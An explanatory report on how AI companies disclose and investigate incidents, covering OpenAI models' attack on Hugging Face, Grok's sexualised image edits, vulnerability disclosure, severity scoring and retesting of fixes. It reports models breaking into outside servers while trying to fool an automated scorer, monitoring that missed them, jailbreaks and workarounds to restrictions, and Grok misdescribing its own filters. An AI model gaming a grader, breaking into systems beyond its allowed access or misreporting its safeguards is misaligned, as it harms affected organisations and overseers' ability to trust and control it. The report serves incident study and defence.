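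The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. They had received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Using these transcripts, they found that the models already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. This corrected a common account in news reports, which had described the motive as cheating on a test.

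OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excluded both the warning signs in late May and the July 19 alert that finally led OpenAI to investigate. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the models did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew.

Forlini also noted that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the models, and that its report was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim needs caution because OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to improve how well its monitors recognised this kind of behaviour, and a detector tuned on a past event is likely to find that event.

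| Item | X and xAI on Grok, January 2026 | OpenAI on GPT-4o, May 2025 | OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | None | Release, first signs and rollback, by day | 16 dated events, including before the break-in |
| Extent | None | None | Dozens of servers and "limited private data" |
| Direct cause | Users' requests | Several training changes that combined badly | Four patterns in the models' behaviour, with examples |
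| Failed safeguards and detection | Possible hacking, with no details | No test for flattery, and testers' doubts overruled | Weaker safeguards during testing, monitoring that didn't cover these tests, and a missed warning |
| Harm | Nothing about the people in the pictures | Types of risk, but no affected users | Affected companies named |
| Corrective actions | New limits, announced on January 14 | Rollback completed, six planned changes without dates | Many, some finished and some planned, mostly without dates |
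| Unknowns | None stated | Cause still under investigation | Review of staff decisions still under way |
| Checking | Nothing | Nothing | Outside reviewers with access to transcripts, for one week of events |

The comparison is a little unfair to X and xAI, because OpenAI could find the cause of the flattery by reviewing its own training changes, while X was dealing with thousands of users and several regulators at once. But X and xAI could still have explained in January why their own checks had failed, as OpenAI did after each of its two incidents.

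Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that companies respond more substantially when they have harmed an organisation than when they have harmed individual users. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted abuse, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation. Hugging Face had its own logs, security staff and public platform, and published a report before OpenAI did, whereas the women in Grok's pictures had only screenshots.

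### How often companies respond at all

Richards and colleagues looked for official responses in the AI Incident Database, where editors began tagging them in 2023. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports or other documents about them. Only 48 of the incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response.

Richards and colleagues also found that 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the database's definition of a response, which is a public, official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. The statement must at least acknowledge the incident directly and without prompting.

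The paper contains two different totals for those reports. It mentions 163 tagged reports, of which 5 qualified, but in one sentence it refers to 5 out of 64. The 163 must be the right base for the percentage:

158 / 163 ≈ 97%

59 / 64 ≈ 92%

The paper repeats "5/163" in its discussion and never explains the 64, which is probably a mistake.

The 97% doesn't measure how many companies responded badly, because many of the tagged reports covered reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers rather than a company's response. A single incident accounted for 28 of these. Other reports included a comment that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, often one that blamed somebody else. For example, after hospital researchers found high error rates in a tool for predicting sepsis, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could tailor it.

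The count of five is more informative. Three of the qualifying responses came from Microsoft after Tay's abusive posts, the operator of a security robot after it hit a toddler, and Google after its Gemini chatbot made historically inaccurate pictures. According to Richards and colleagues, even the official responses contained nothing specific about what the companies had learned or would do differently. The database relies on what people submit, almost all of it from English-language media, so it will have missed some company statements. Both of OpenAI's postmortems came too late for the study.

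In a larger study, Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. The model found responses in 6,902 entries, of which 6,893 were classified. Denial and avoidance made up 0.9 to 1.3% of the labels, depending on the collection. Because an entry could have up to five labels, the share of entries was higher, at 3.3 to 4.4%, or about one in 25.

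That percentage is probably too low, as the researchers note. Explicit denials make news, but a company's silence rarely does. The percentage excludes the 2,803 entries in which the language model found no reported response, though some of them must concern companies that said nothing. The study also used only one article per entry, and an article about Grok from January 2 couldn't have included Musk's denial of January 14. Finally, the researchers meant to count legal defences as litigation, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT might not appear as a denial.

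The labels involve a lot of judgement. When two people independently classified 300 of the entries, 66% of the labels that either person applied were applied by both. Each agreed more closely with the language model, at 76% and 81%.

The study records the actions that news articles reported, not whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked. The most common label, investigating the incident, appeared in 30 to 43% of entries. A company that announces an investigation and abandons it gets the same label as one that finds the cause. X's January 14 announcement would count as a restriction even though a reporter could still get around it. So the low figure for denial doesn't mean that the problems in the other 96% of entries were solved.

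### Reasons for saying little

Lawyers often advise silence because opponents can quote whatever a company admits. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* used OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortem this way. It compared the company's admission that it had no specific test for flattery with an earlier promise of "rigorous measurement", and concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely, an argument a plaintiff could also make.

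This is a good reason to choose words carefully but a weaker reason to publish nothing. Silence may only delay disclosure, because a lawsuit can force the company to disclose its internal records. A company can also state dates, counts and product changes without admitting negligence. Denials are risky too. If xAI's records contained the kind of image that Musk said he knew nothing about, his post would be more damaging than a plain account of the numbers.

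Litigation and privacy are stronger reasons to withhold details when a case concerns one person. In the Raine lawsuit, for example, almost any detail could affect the outcome. A company can't publish a user's chats just because the user has been in the news, though it may be able to explain its own decision, as OpenAI did in its letter to Canada about the Tumbler Ridge account. When there are thousands of victims, totals and broad age groups don't identify any of them. Small groups need more care, because neighbours may be able to identify victims described as "three pupils at one school". The company could show victims any passage about them before publishing it.

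Companies also worry that a postmortem will teach imitators, as it would if it included a working prompt. But readers rarely need the exact wording. It is usually enough to explain how the safeguard failed, for example that a filter checked requests for certain words and missed harmless-looking substitutes. The company can give independent reviewers the full details and publish more once its own tests show that the prompt no longer works. In the Grok case, withholding the prompts would have done little to stop imitators because many of the requests were already public.

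Companies also commonly delay publication because their investigation is unfinished. On July 24, 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would publish a technical report after completing its review. Other AI executives were already demanding more information. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, which Coombs would class as compensation.

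Before publishing its full report on August 26, OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account in late July and added seven points to its own earlier post, as Fortune (2026) reported. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later corrected its account by reporting limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarifying that some other incidents were unrelated. He argues that such changes are not a sign of bad reporting, as long as the company discloses and dates them.

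Viral misuse calls for the same approach, because without an official account people will rely on guesses or, in Grok's case, on text from the chatbot. On December 28, X and xAI could have stated on a public page that strangers were using @Grok to undress people in photos and that staff were looking for a way to stop them. They could then have added dated entries to the page as they learned the number of images and the cause, and as they imposed each restriction.

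## Which practices from security and software engineering carry over

Software companies already publish dated updates of this kind when one of their services fails. They also have established ways to receive reports of flaws, rate them and review what went wrong, and the aviation industry has long experience investigating accidents. AI companies have started to borrow these methods, but each depends on conditions that viral misuse often doesn't meet.

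### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher privately sends a product's maker a description of a security flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The maker's engineers repeat the steps, confirm the flaw and write a patch. Both sides keep the flaw secret until an agreed date, often a few months away, when the researcher publishes it. The delay helps keep attackers from learning about the flaw before users can install the patch.

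When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform all of them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

Reporting a flaw privately depends on the flaw being secret, other people being able to reproduce it, and the maker being able to repair it. When misuse goes viral, the flaw is no longer secret. In early January 2026, anyone on X could read and copy the requests that made Grok undress people in images, so keeping quiet about them would have protected nobody. Private reporting is still useful for tricks that aren't public yet, such as a new way around the restrictions X announced on January 14.

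Random outputs make AI flaws harder to reproduce. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for useful reports of safety problems. It accepts reports of hostile text that hijacks someone's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, which would still hijack about 100 agents if someone tried it on 1,000.

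*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the 50% rule far too demanding. It noted that only six reports had been rewarded and that the recent average payout was $250, the programme's minimum, though it said the most likely explanation was that the systems were mostly robust. Under a better rule, researchers would report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, say 7 out of 50, and staff would weigh the success rate against the possible harm.

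The repair is also less final. A software patch removes the faulty code, while an AI company usually just makes the model less likely to comply, and users may find new wording that works. However, the company can update a hosted AI product for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything, so the period of silence can be shorter.

Most companies' disclosure policies weren't written with misuse in mind. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found no public reporting channel at 36% of them. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, three accepted reports about them. All nine companies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it.

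The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Some said the behaviour was normal for a language model, had no measurable effect on security or couldn't be reproduced consistently. Google said fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

Somebody who noticed in mid-2025 that Grok would undress strangers in photos would therefore have had trouble reporting it as a vulnerability. xAI, now SpaceXAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty programme and gives an email address for them instead. In October 2025, about two months before the surge in sexualised images, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

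### A reporting system for AI flaws

In March 2025 a team led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and researchers at Stanford and elsewhere proposed a disclosure system designed for AI. It covers "flaws", a broader category than security vulnerabilities. A flaw is anything that lets someone violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a chatbot's willingness to undress strangers would count. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals:

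- a standard report form, with rules that require researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly
- safe harbours, which are promises not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers had done about them

The centre would also help when several models share a flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how the centre could use tags to route reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

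*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for reporting problems with AI, designed after comparing 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three of those systems accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most recorded only the model's name in a standard way. Developers also need to know the version and how the person accessed the model. A report that named only "Grok" wouldn't have shown whether the problem was in @Grok's replies, X's editor or the separate app, which had different restrictions.

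The FLARE-AI reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are required. The reporter can then send the same report to several developers, security bodies and databases.

The question about child abuse material would have mattered in the Grok case, because it can be a crime even to possess such an image or submit it as evidence. Few of the 12 existing systems gave reporters guidance on this. FLARE-AI directs reporters to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

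OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the flaw-reporting system, but that doesn't commit them to act on the reports they receive. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the system was still a demo when it launched on July 1, 2026, and delivered reports to a few organisations.

**Legal protection** for outside researchers has also improved. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Customers that do so promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if a third party does. They also grant limited exemptions from their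 terms of service.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

A company's own promise of legal protection may leave the same gap. In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic promised not to pursue good-faith researchers who followed the rules, and allowed them to report similar flaws to other companies. But it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content from the programme and gave a separate email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when a company excludes jailbreaks this way, its legal protection may not clearly cover the people who find them.

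A safe harbour cannot replace the consent of the person in a photo or make illegal images legal. Researchers testing whether a product undresses people should use pictures of consenting adults or invented people, and leave tests involving children to organisations with the legal authority to do them.

**Coordination between companies** is the least developed of these practices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with channels specifically for reporting jailbreaks, and that these mostly covered weapons and hacking. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test. Its broader safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. That programme excludes jailbreaks in general, though OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

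Both companies require researchers in their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even after the company has fixed the problem. It isn't clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer channel for hacking-related jailbreaks is more open, since anyone can submit a report without such an agreement and tell other affected companies. Anthropic opened it after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains the difference between the channels. That is plausible, but there is also a better reason to keep biological weapon jailbreaks secret, because once a recipe is public, no patch can protect people from it.

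### Identifiers and severity scores

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Each entry gives a vulnerability its own number, so a software maker and a hospital can be sure they are discussing the same one. The entry identifies the affected product and versions, so the hospital can check whether it uses any of them. The catalogue works best when the defect is discrete and the product has fixed versions.

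Some AI flaws fit this description. Piao and colleagues mention one in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers use hostile text to make its agent run any code they chose. Cursor patched it. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group on AI concluded that most problems arise in applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and that many attacks on models exploit properties of machine learning in general.

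A CVE entry for Grok's undressing of people would be difficult to write. Users couldn't check a version number to see whether they were affected, because the restrictions changed on the company's servers and differed by access route and country. There was also more than one defect: the model would make the pictures, the filters missed harmless-looking words, and the product let strangers edit photos in public.

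Numbering incidents works better than numbering flaws, because a company can group reports about the same event without identifying a single technical cause. The AI Incident Database already assigns incident numbers, and a company can add the dates, the model and the route through which people misused it.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. According to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, the base score describes characteristics that stay constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case.

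In version 4.0, the base score combines five fields on how easily someone can exploit a flaw with six on the resulting damage. Sophos lists the possible values for several of these fields, and Rapid7 (2023) defines the damage fields. The table applies the fields to Grok's public image editing as it worked just before the first restriction on January 8, 2026.

| Field | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
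| Attack vector | Network | People could do it over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | A short, plain request was often enough |
| Attack requirements | None | The product allowed it by default |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone could open an account |
| User interaction | None | The person in the photo didn't have to do anything |
| Confidentiality | None | The photo was already public, and the fake body revealed no real data |
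| Integrity | None | The original photo and X's other data stayed intact |
| Availability | None | X and Grok kept working |

The last three fields each appear twice in CVSS, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems that the attack affects. Here all six values are "None". The flaw gets the highest CVSS ratings for ease of exploitation, but its score is 0 because it causes no damage that CVSS measures.

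A scorer could argue that a fake nude makes the available information about a person less accurate, and rate the loss of integrity as high. That one change would move the score from 0 into the "High" band, which starts at 7. A score that depends so heavily on how the scorer interprets the word "integrity" isn't a useful measure of the harm.

CVSS also has no field for the number of victims, their ages or how far the pictures spread. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a safety field, but it concerns physical injury and doesn't affect the score. Grok's ability to undress people in pictures did far more damage in January than it had the previous summer, because many more people were using it.

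*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used language models to score eight jailbreak attacks with an older version of CVSS. The scores ranged from 5.4 to 8.2, which looks normal for software flaws, though the models' ratings differed for some of the effects. But CVSS has no field for what a jailbroken model goes on to produce, so a jailbreak that produces a rude joke could get the same score as one that produces instructions for a bomb.

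Anthropic has drafted a separate scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help hackers. It combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

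Anthropic didn't design the scale for image abuse, where it would give a misleading result. Apps for undressing people already existed, so an assessor could decide that Grok added nothing and stop at 0. The assessor would be repeating the "available elsewhere" argument and overlooking that Grok made such pictures free and easy to produce and posted them publicly beneath the victim's own photo. A scale for viral misuse should start with the harm to each victim, then consider how many people can cause it and how fast the misuse is growing.

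The result also depends on who applies such a scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the effort but point out that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of their own flaws. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often a company overrules the expert.

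### Blameless postmortems

Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping large online services running. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they saw, what they did and why it made sense at the time. Reviewers then look for conditions that made mistakes likely, such as a confusing screen or a missing test. They assume everyone meant well and did their best with the information they had. They avoid blaming individuals, because people who expect punishment tend to leave things out.

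Someone who uses Grok to humiliate a classmate doesn't meet that assumption. The company still needs to find out what the user did, but it should handle the misconduct through bans and, where necessary, the police. It can review its own staff's decisions separately, without treating the user's guilt as a complete explanation.

The decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account is a good candidate for a blameless review, which would ask:

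- What information did the reviewers and leaders have, and did they have the same information?
- What did each of them understand by "credible and imminent"?
- Could a reviewer who disagreed with the decision take it to someone else?
- Why did the system for catching banned users miss the second account?

The company can answer these questions without deciding who was a bad employee. A reviewer who fears losing their job over a difficult judgement may start reporting every ambiguous user to the police, which would also cause harm.

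The shooter killed eight people, and their families might reasonably see a blameless review as a way for the company to excuse itself. The review shouldn't replace accountability. Leaders remain responsible for the rules they set and any warnings they knowingly ignored, and the courts may examine both.

Staff can also act in bad faith. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A blameless review could examine how the change reached users without anyone stopping it. If the person who made it knew it broke company rules, a separate disciplinary process should deal with that.

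The company should keep two files. One holds the evidence about the user, with strict limits on who can read it. The other explains the company's decisions, and as many staff as possible should read it, including those who work on other products.

### Aviation-style investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents and has legal powers to obtain evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, but the board decides what to examine and publishes its own findings on the probable cause. It doesn't decide who is legally liable. Because the board is permanent, its staff can compare a new accident with old ones.

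AI companies face no equivalent of an independent air accident investigation, in which the airline can't choose which minutes of a flight recording to hand over. Regulators can demand records about misuse, but they are usually looking for a breach of the law, so companies have reason to answer cautiously. METR and Redwood Research came closer to an independent investigation when they examined the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose which week of events they could study.

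The three kinds of material that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep would answer different questions about the Grok images:

- Activity logs would show what people asked for, how often Grok refused and whether the same users kept trying.
- System documentation and access would show which model, system prompt and filters were running, and let investigators test the old version.
- Information about tools would show how @Grok could take a photo from a stranger's post and publish the altered version below it.

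Ezell and colleagues also describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision, and the wider organisation. In a misuse case, a malicious user may have committed the unsafe act, but the other levels still apply to the company.

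At X and xAI, for example, one condition was that @Grok's edits appeared publicly by default. At the supervision level, investigators would ask who approved the "Edit Image" button and what they had tested. At the organisational level, they would ask why xAI had overlooked misuse by large numbers of people in its privacy assessment.

AI investigators would face a privacy problem that is less common in aviation. The evidence may include thousands of private conversations and pictures of victims, some of them illegal to possess. Investigators would need explicit legal authority to hold this material, and would have to publish their findings without most of the evidence. They would also need access sooner than crash investigators do, because a company may delete its logs on a schedule, while wreckage remains after a crash.

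### Near misses and incident sharing

The aviation industry also learns from events that hurt nobody. NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and dangerous situations. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons, and the US aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them. Without that protection, a pilot who nearly caused a collision would have good reason to say nothing.

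For misuse, the reporter would usually be an employee, because malicious users won't report themselves. Suppose an engineer discovers that an update switched off an image filter for an hour, then confirms from the logs that nobody exploited it. Other companies could learn from that near miss. A request that the filter blocked as intended isn't a near miss, and counting such requests would produce millions of useless reports.

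In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok was publicly producing images that undressed women. Harm had already occurred, so this was a small incident rather than a near miss, and it could have warned xAI about a much larger one. A reporting system should collect both small incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between the two as an open problem, but companies can start by asking staff to report any case in which a safeguard failed, even if luck or another safeguard prevented the harm.

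Several organisations collect or share information about AI incidents and flaws in 2026. Each does part of the job.

| Organisation or system | What it collects or shares | Limitation for viral misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm and near harm | Depends heavily on news coverage and has no company logs |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Doesn't verify the articles |
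| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities, which it helps companies fix together | Concerned with flaws, not with what happened to victims |
| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed reports of AI incidents | Its form has 53 fields, which may discourage reporters |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information that its member companies share under an agreement | Outsiders can't see how much they share |
| FLARE-AI | One report sent to several recipients | Reached only a few organisations at launch |

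The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could probably help most during a viral episode. A company that discovers a successful trick could warn the other members the same day, before people try it on their products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use their information-sharing agreement. Even a monthly count of warnings would show whether the agreement works.

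But companies are least likely to share reports voluntarily when they most want to avoid attention. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors. One possible reason is liability, since a written warning can help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the danger. In aviation, legal protection reduced the fear of liability for individual pilots. Lawmakers could similarly protect near-miss reports while still letting victims use a company's other records in court.

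### The case for content moderation and product safety

Some companies think security is the wrong model for much of this. When Google announced a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, it left out jailbreaks and other content problems. According to SecurityWeek, the company said "We don’t believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for them, though it still encouraged researchers to report them. Piao and colleagues compare AI with a spell-checker, which nobody expects to reject an abusive letter. On this view, it is new for people to expect a product to prevent its users from doing harm.

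Content moderators already judge large numbers of posts with little context, let users appeal, and publish figures on what they removed. Product safety specialists ask whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse and designed the product differently. They may recall a product even when the people misusing it are to blame.

These approaches fit the Grok case better than security practices do. The product did what strangers asked, so a security team looking for unauthorised access to X would have found nothing wrong. The most useful early change would have been to stop strangers from editing other people's photos.

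Security methods become more useful once users start looking for ways around the restrictions, as they did with Grok. They also suit cases such as the espionage campaign that used Claude, where other organisations needed technical details to find the same attackers. Google may be too pessimistic about fixing jailbreaks. It says this takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. If they are right, a private report from a researcher can be worth paying for.

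A company can use all three approaches, provided each report reaches someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product and found that they could flag a bad answer but couldn't explain the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement after clicking the thumbs-down button. A moderator who gets such a report may remove one output without telling the engineers that thousands of people could produce the same thing.

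### What to keep, change and leave out

| Practice | Carries over | Carries over with changes | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Private reports of tricks that aren't public yet | Success rates instead of exact reproduction, shorter periods of silence for hosted products, and legal protection that explicitly covers jailbreaks | Secrecy about misuse that anyone can already see and copy |
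| CVE and CVSS | CVE numbers for specific defects in AI applications | Incident numbers with dates and routes, and severity scales based on harm to people | CVSS scores for harmful content |
| Blameless postmortems | Honest accounts from staff who acted in good faith | A separate process for leaders or staff who knowingly ignored warnings or broke rules | The assumption of good faith for a malicious user |
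| Aviation-style investigation and near-miss reporting | Looking for causes beyond the last person involved, and protecting staff who report near misses | A permanent investigating body with legal authority to see private and illegal material | Reliance on physical evidence that survives without the company's help |

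## Testing whether the changes last

A company that handles reports well still has to show that its fixes work. On January 14, 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Anyone could check this, and several journalists and researchers who did were soon getting sexualised images again.

That doesn't necessarily mean X lied. "We fixed it" can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the company announced a change, it deployed the change, the change reduced the harm, or the change still works months later.

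| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company announced a change | A dated statement of which requests, routes, users and countries the change covers | Wording too vague to test |
| The company deployed it | A change log, or outside tests on every route the change should cover | A successful test on one route |
| It reduced the harm | The same measurement before and after, with totals as well as percentages | A trend that was fading anyway, or users who moved to another route |
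| It still works | The same tests, repeated on a schedule and after every update | A lack of news stories |

A chatbot's statements about its own restrictions are not evidence that the changes have lasted, because it can't be relied on to report accurately which filters its company has switched on. On January 20, a Euronews reporter asked Grok for a sexual image. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok declined and added, "You cannot reliably generate naked or half-naked images through Grok right now." The refusal is one data point, but the explanation is no better evidence than the apology Grok wrote when a user asked for one.

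### How to run a retest

A retest repeats the harmful requests after the announced fix. Testers should start with the exact wording that caused the problem and send it by every route into the product. For Grok, the routes are tagging @Grok, the chat inside X, the separate app, and the website. Limits also differed between paying and free users and between countries, so a thorough tester has about a dozen combinations to try before varying the wording.

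Testing every route is tedious, but skipping one can invalidate the whole result. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit research group, looked at what was still possible on January 9, when X had just limited @Grok's image generation to paying users. Anyone could still make nudified images on Grok's website without logging in, and any age check there was just a box to tick. A tester who tried only @Grok with a free account would have missed this and reported that the restriction was a complete success.

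The next step is to test paraphrases. CIR collected 1,625 requests to Grok from one hour on January 7 and found that more than half used similar or repeated language. A filter for those phrases could have stopped a lot of abuse within hours, which is a good argument for adding one. But the filter would also do very well in a retest that used the same phrases, even if people could still get the same picture by choosing another verb. Testers should therefore write new versions of each request and keep some private, so that the company can't block them before the next round.

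The people in the photos should vary too. In CIR's sample, 72% of the requests concerned women, and a company that tunes its filters to the typical victim may leave others unprotected.

Because outputs are partly random, testers have to run each request many times and should report the number of failures out of the total attempts. They need to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, since people will disagree about borderline images such as a picture of somebody in a tight dress. They should also count error messages and unanswered requests separately from refusals, because an overloaded server can fail to produce harmful images without refusing the request.

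A product that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the company also needs to test legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones. For an image editor, these might include changing the colour of a coat or putting a graduation gown on a student. Anthropic's filter for its model Fable 5 blocked many harmless biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company asked experts about the rules, retrained the filter and then checked for both kinds of error. Anthropic confirmed that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful content while blocking fewer benign requests. Checking for both kinds of error is the right method, but a percentage for each would have been better, since "generally" is vague for a safeguard against biological weapons.

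The testers then repeat the test a week later, a month later and after every new model release, because companies often change their products and sometimes loosen a safeguard on purpose, as Anthropic did here.

### What a clean result can't rule out

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts and the product refuses every time. This sounds convincing, but a product that fails fairly often could do the same by luck. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 refusals in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't reasonably exclude:

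(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the product could still fail about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts without a failure gives roughly the upper limit on the failure rate. Testers need about 300 such attempts to get that limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sending one sentence 60 times tests that sentence thoroughly but shows very little about whether a different sentence would get through. Ten sentences sent six times each are better, but still aren't 60 independent tests, because a filter that blocks a sentence once will probably block it again.

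Whether a small failure rate matters depends on how many people are trying. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X in the 11 days from December 29, 2025. If 1% of them had been failures of a safeguard, that would have meant:

4,600,000 / 11 ≈ 418,000 images a day

418,000 × 0.01 ≈ 4,200 failures a day

Conger and colleagues' count of 4.4 million images in nine days gives a figure nearer 4,900 a day. Both figures treat every image as the result of attempted misuse, which is too harsh. If only the 65% that the nonprofit CCDH classed as sexualised came from such attempts, the first figure falls to about 2,700 a day. Even so, a company could pass 60 tests in a row, announce the result truthfully and still be producing thousands of these images every day. Passing 60 tests also can't rule out a failure rate of 5%, at which the first calculation gives about 20,000 a day.

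These volumes are from the peak of the trend, and a safeguard's 1% failure rate would do much less damage in a quiet month. But the next viral trend will bring the volume back at a time the company doesn't control.

Showing that a fix has failed is much easier than showing that it works. A single picture can refute the claim that a product no longer makes such pictures, so a reporter can run a useful test in an afternoon. Confirming the claim takes hundreds of attempts and usually the company's help.

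### The Grok retests, January to July 2026

CIR's check on January 9 came before the wider restrictions, so it is best read as a baseline. In 15 minutes, its analysts found two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok, and a method that kept non-consensual images of adults from being deleted. They reported all three to X. The analysts were outsiders who found these by looking at what users were doing, so the company's staff could have found them just as quickly.

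By mid-January, AI Forensics had measured a steep drop in revealing images from @Grok. But on January 19 it looked at a different route, users' conversations with Grok. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the "overwhelming majority" of the content in 2,000 of these conversations showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the content was deepfakes of politicians, and some showed people who appeared to be minors, which the group reported to the French authorities.

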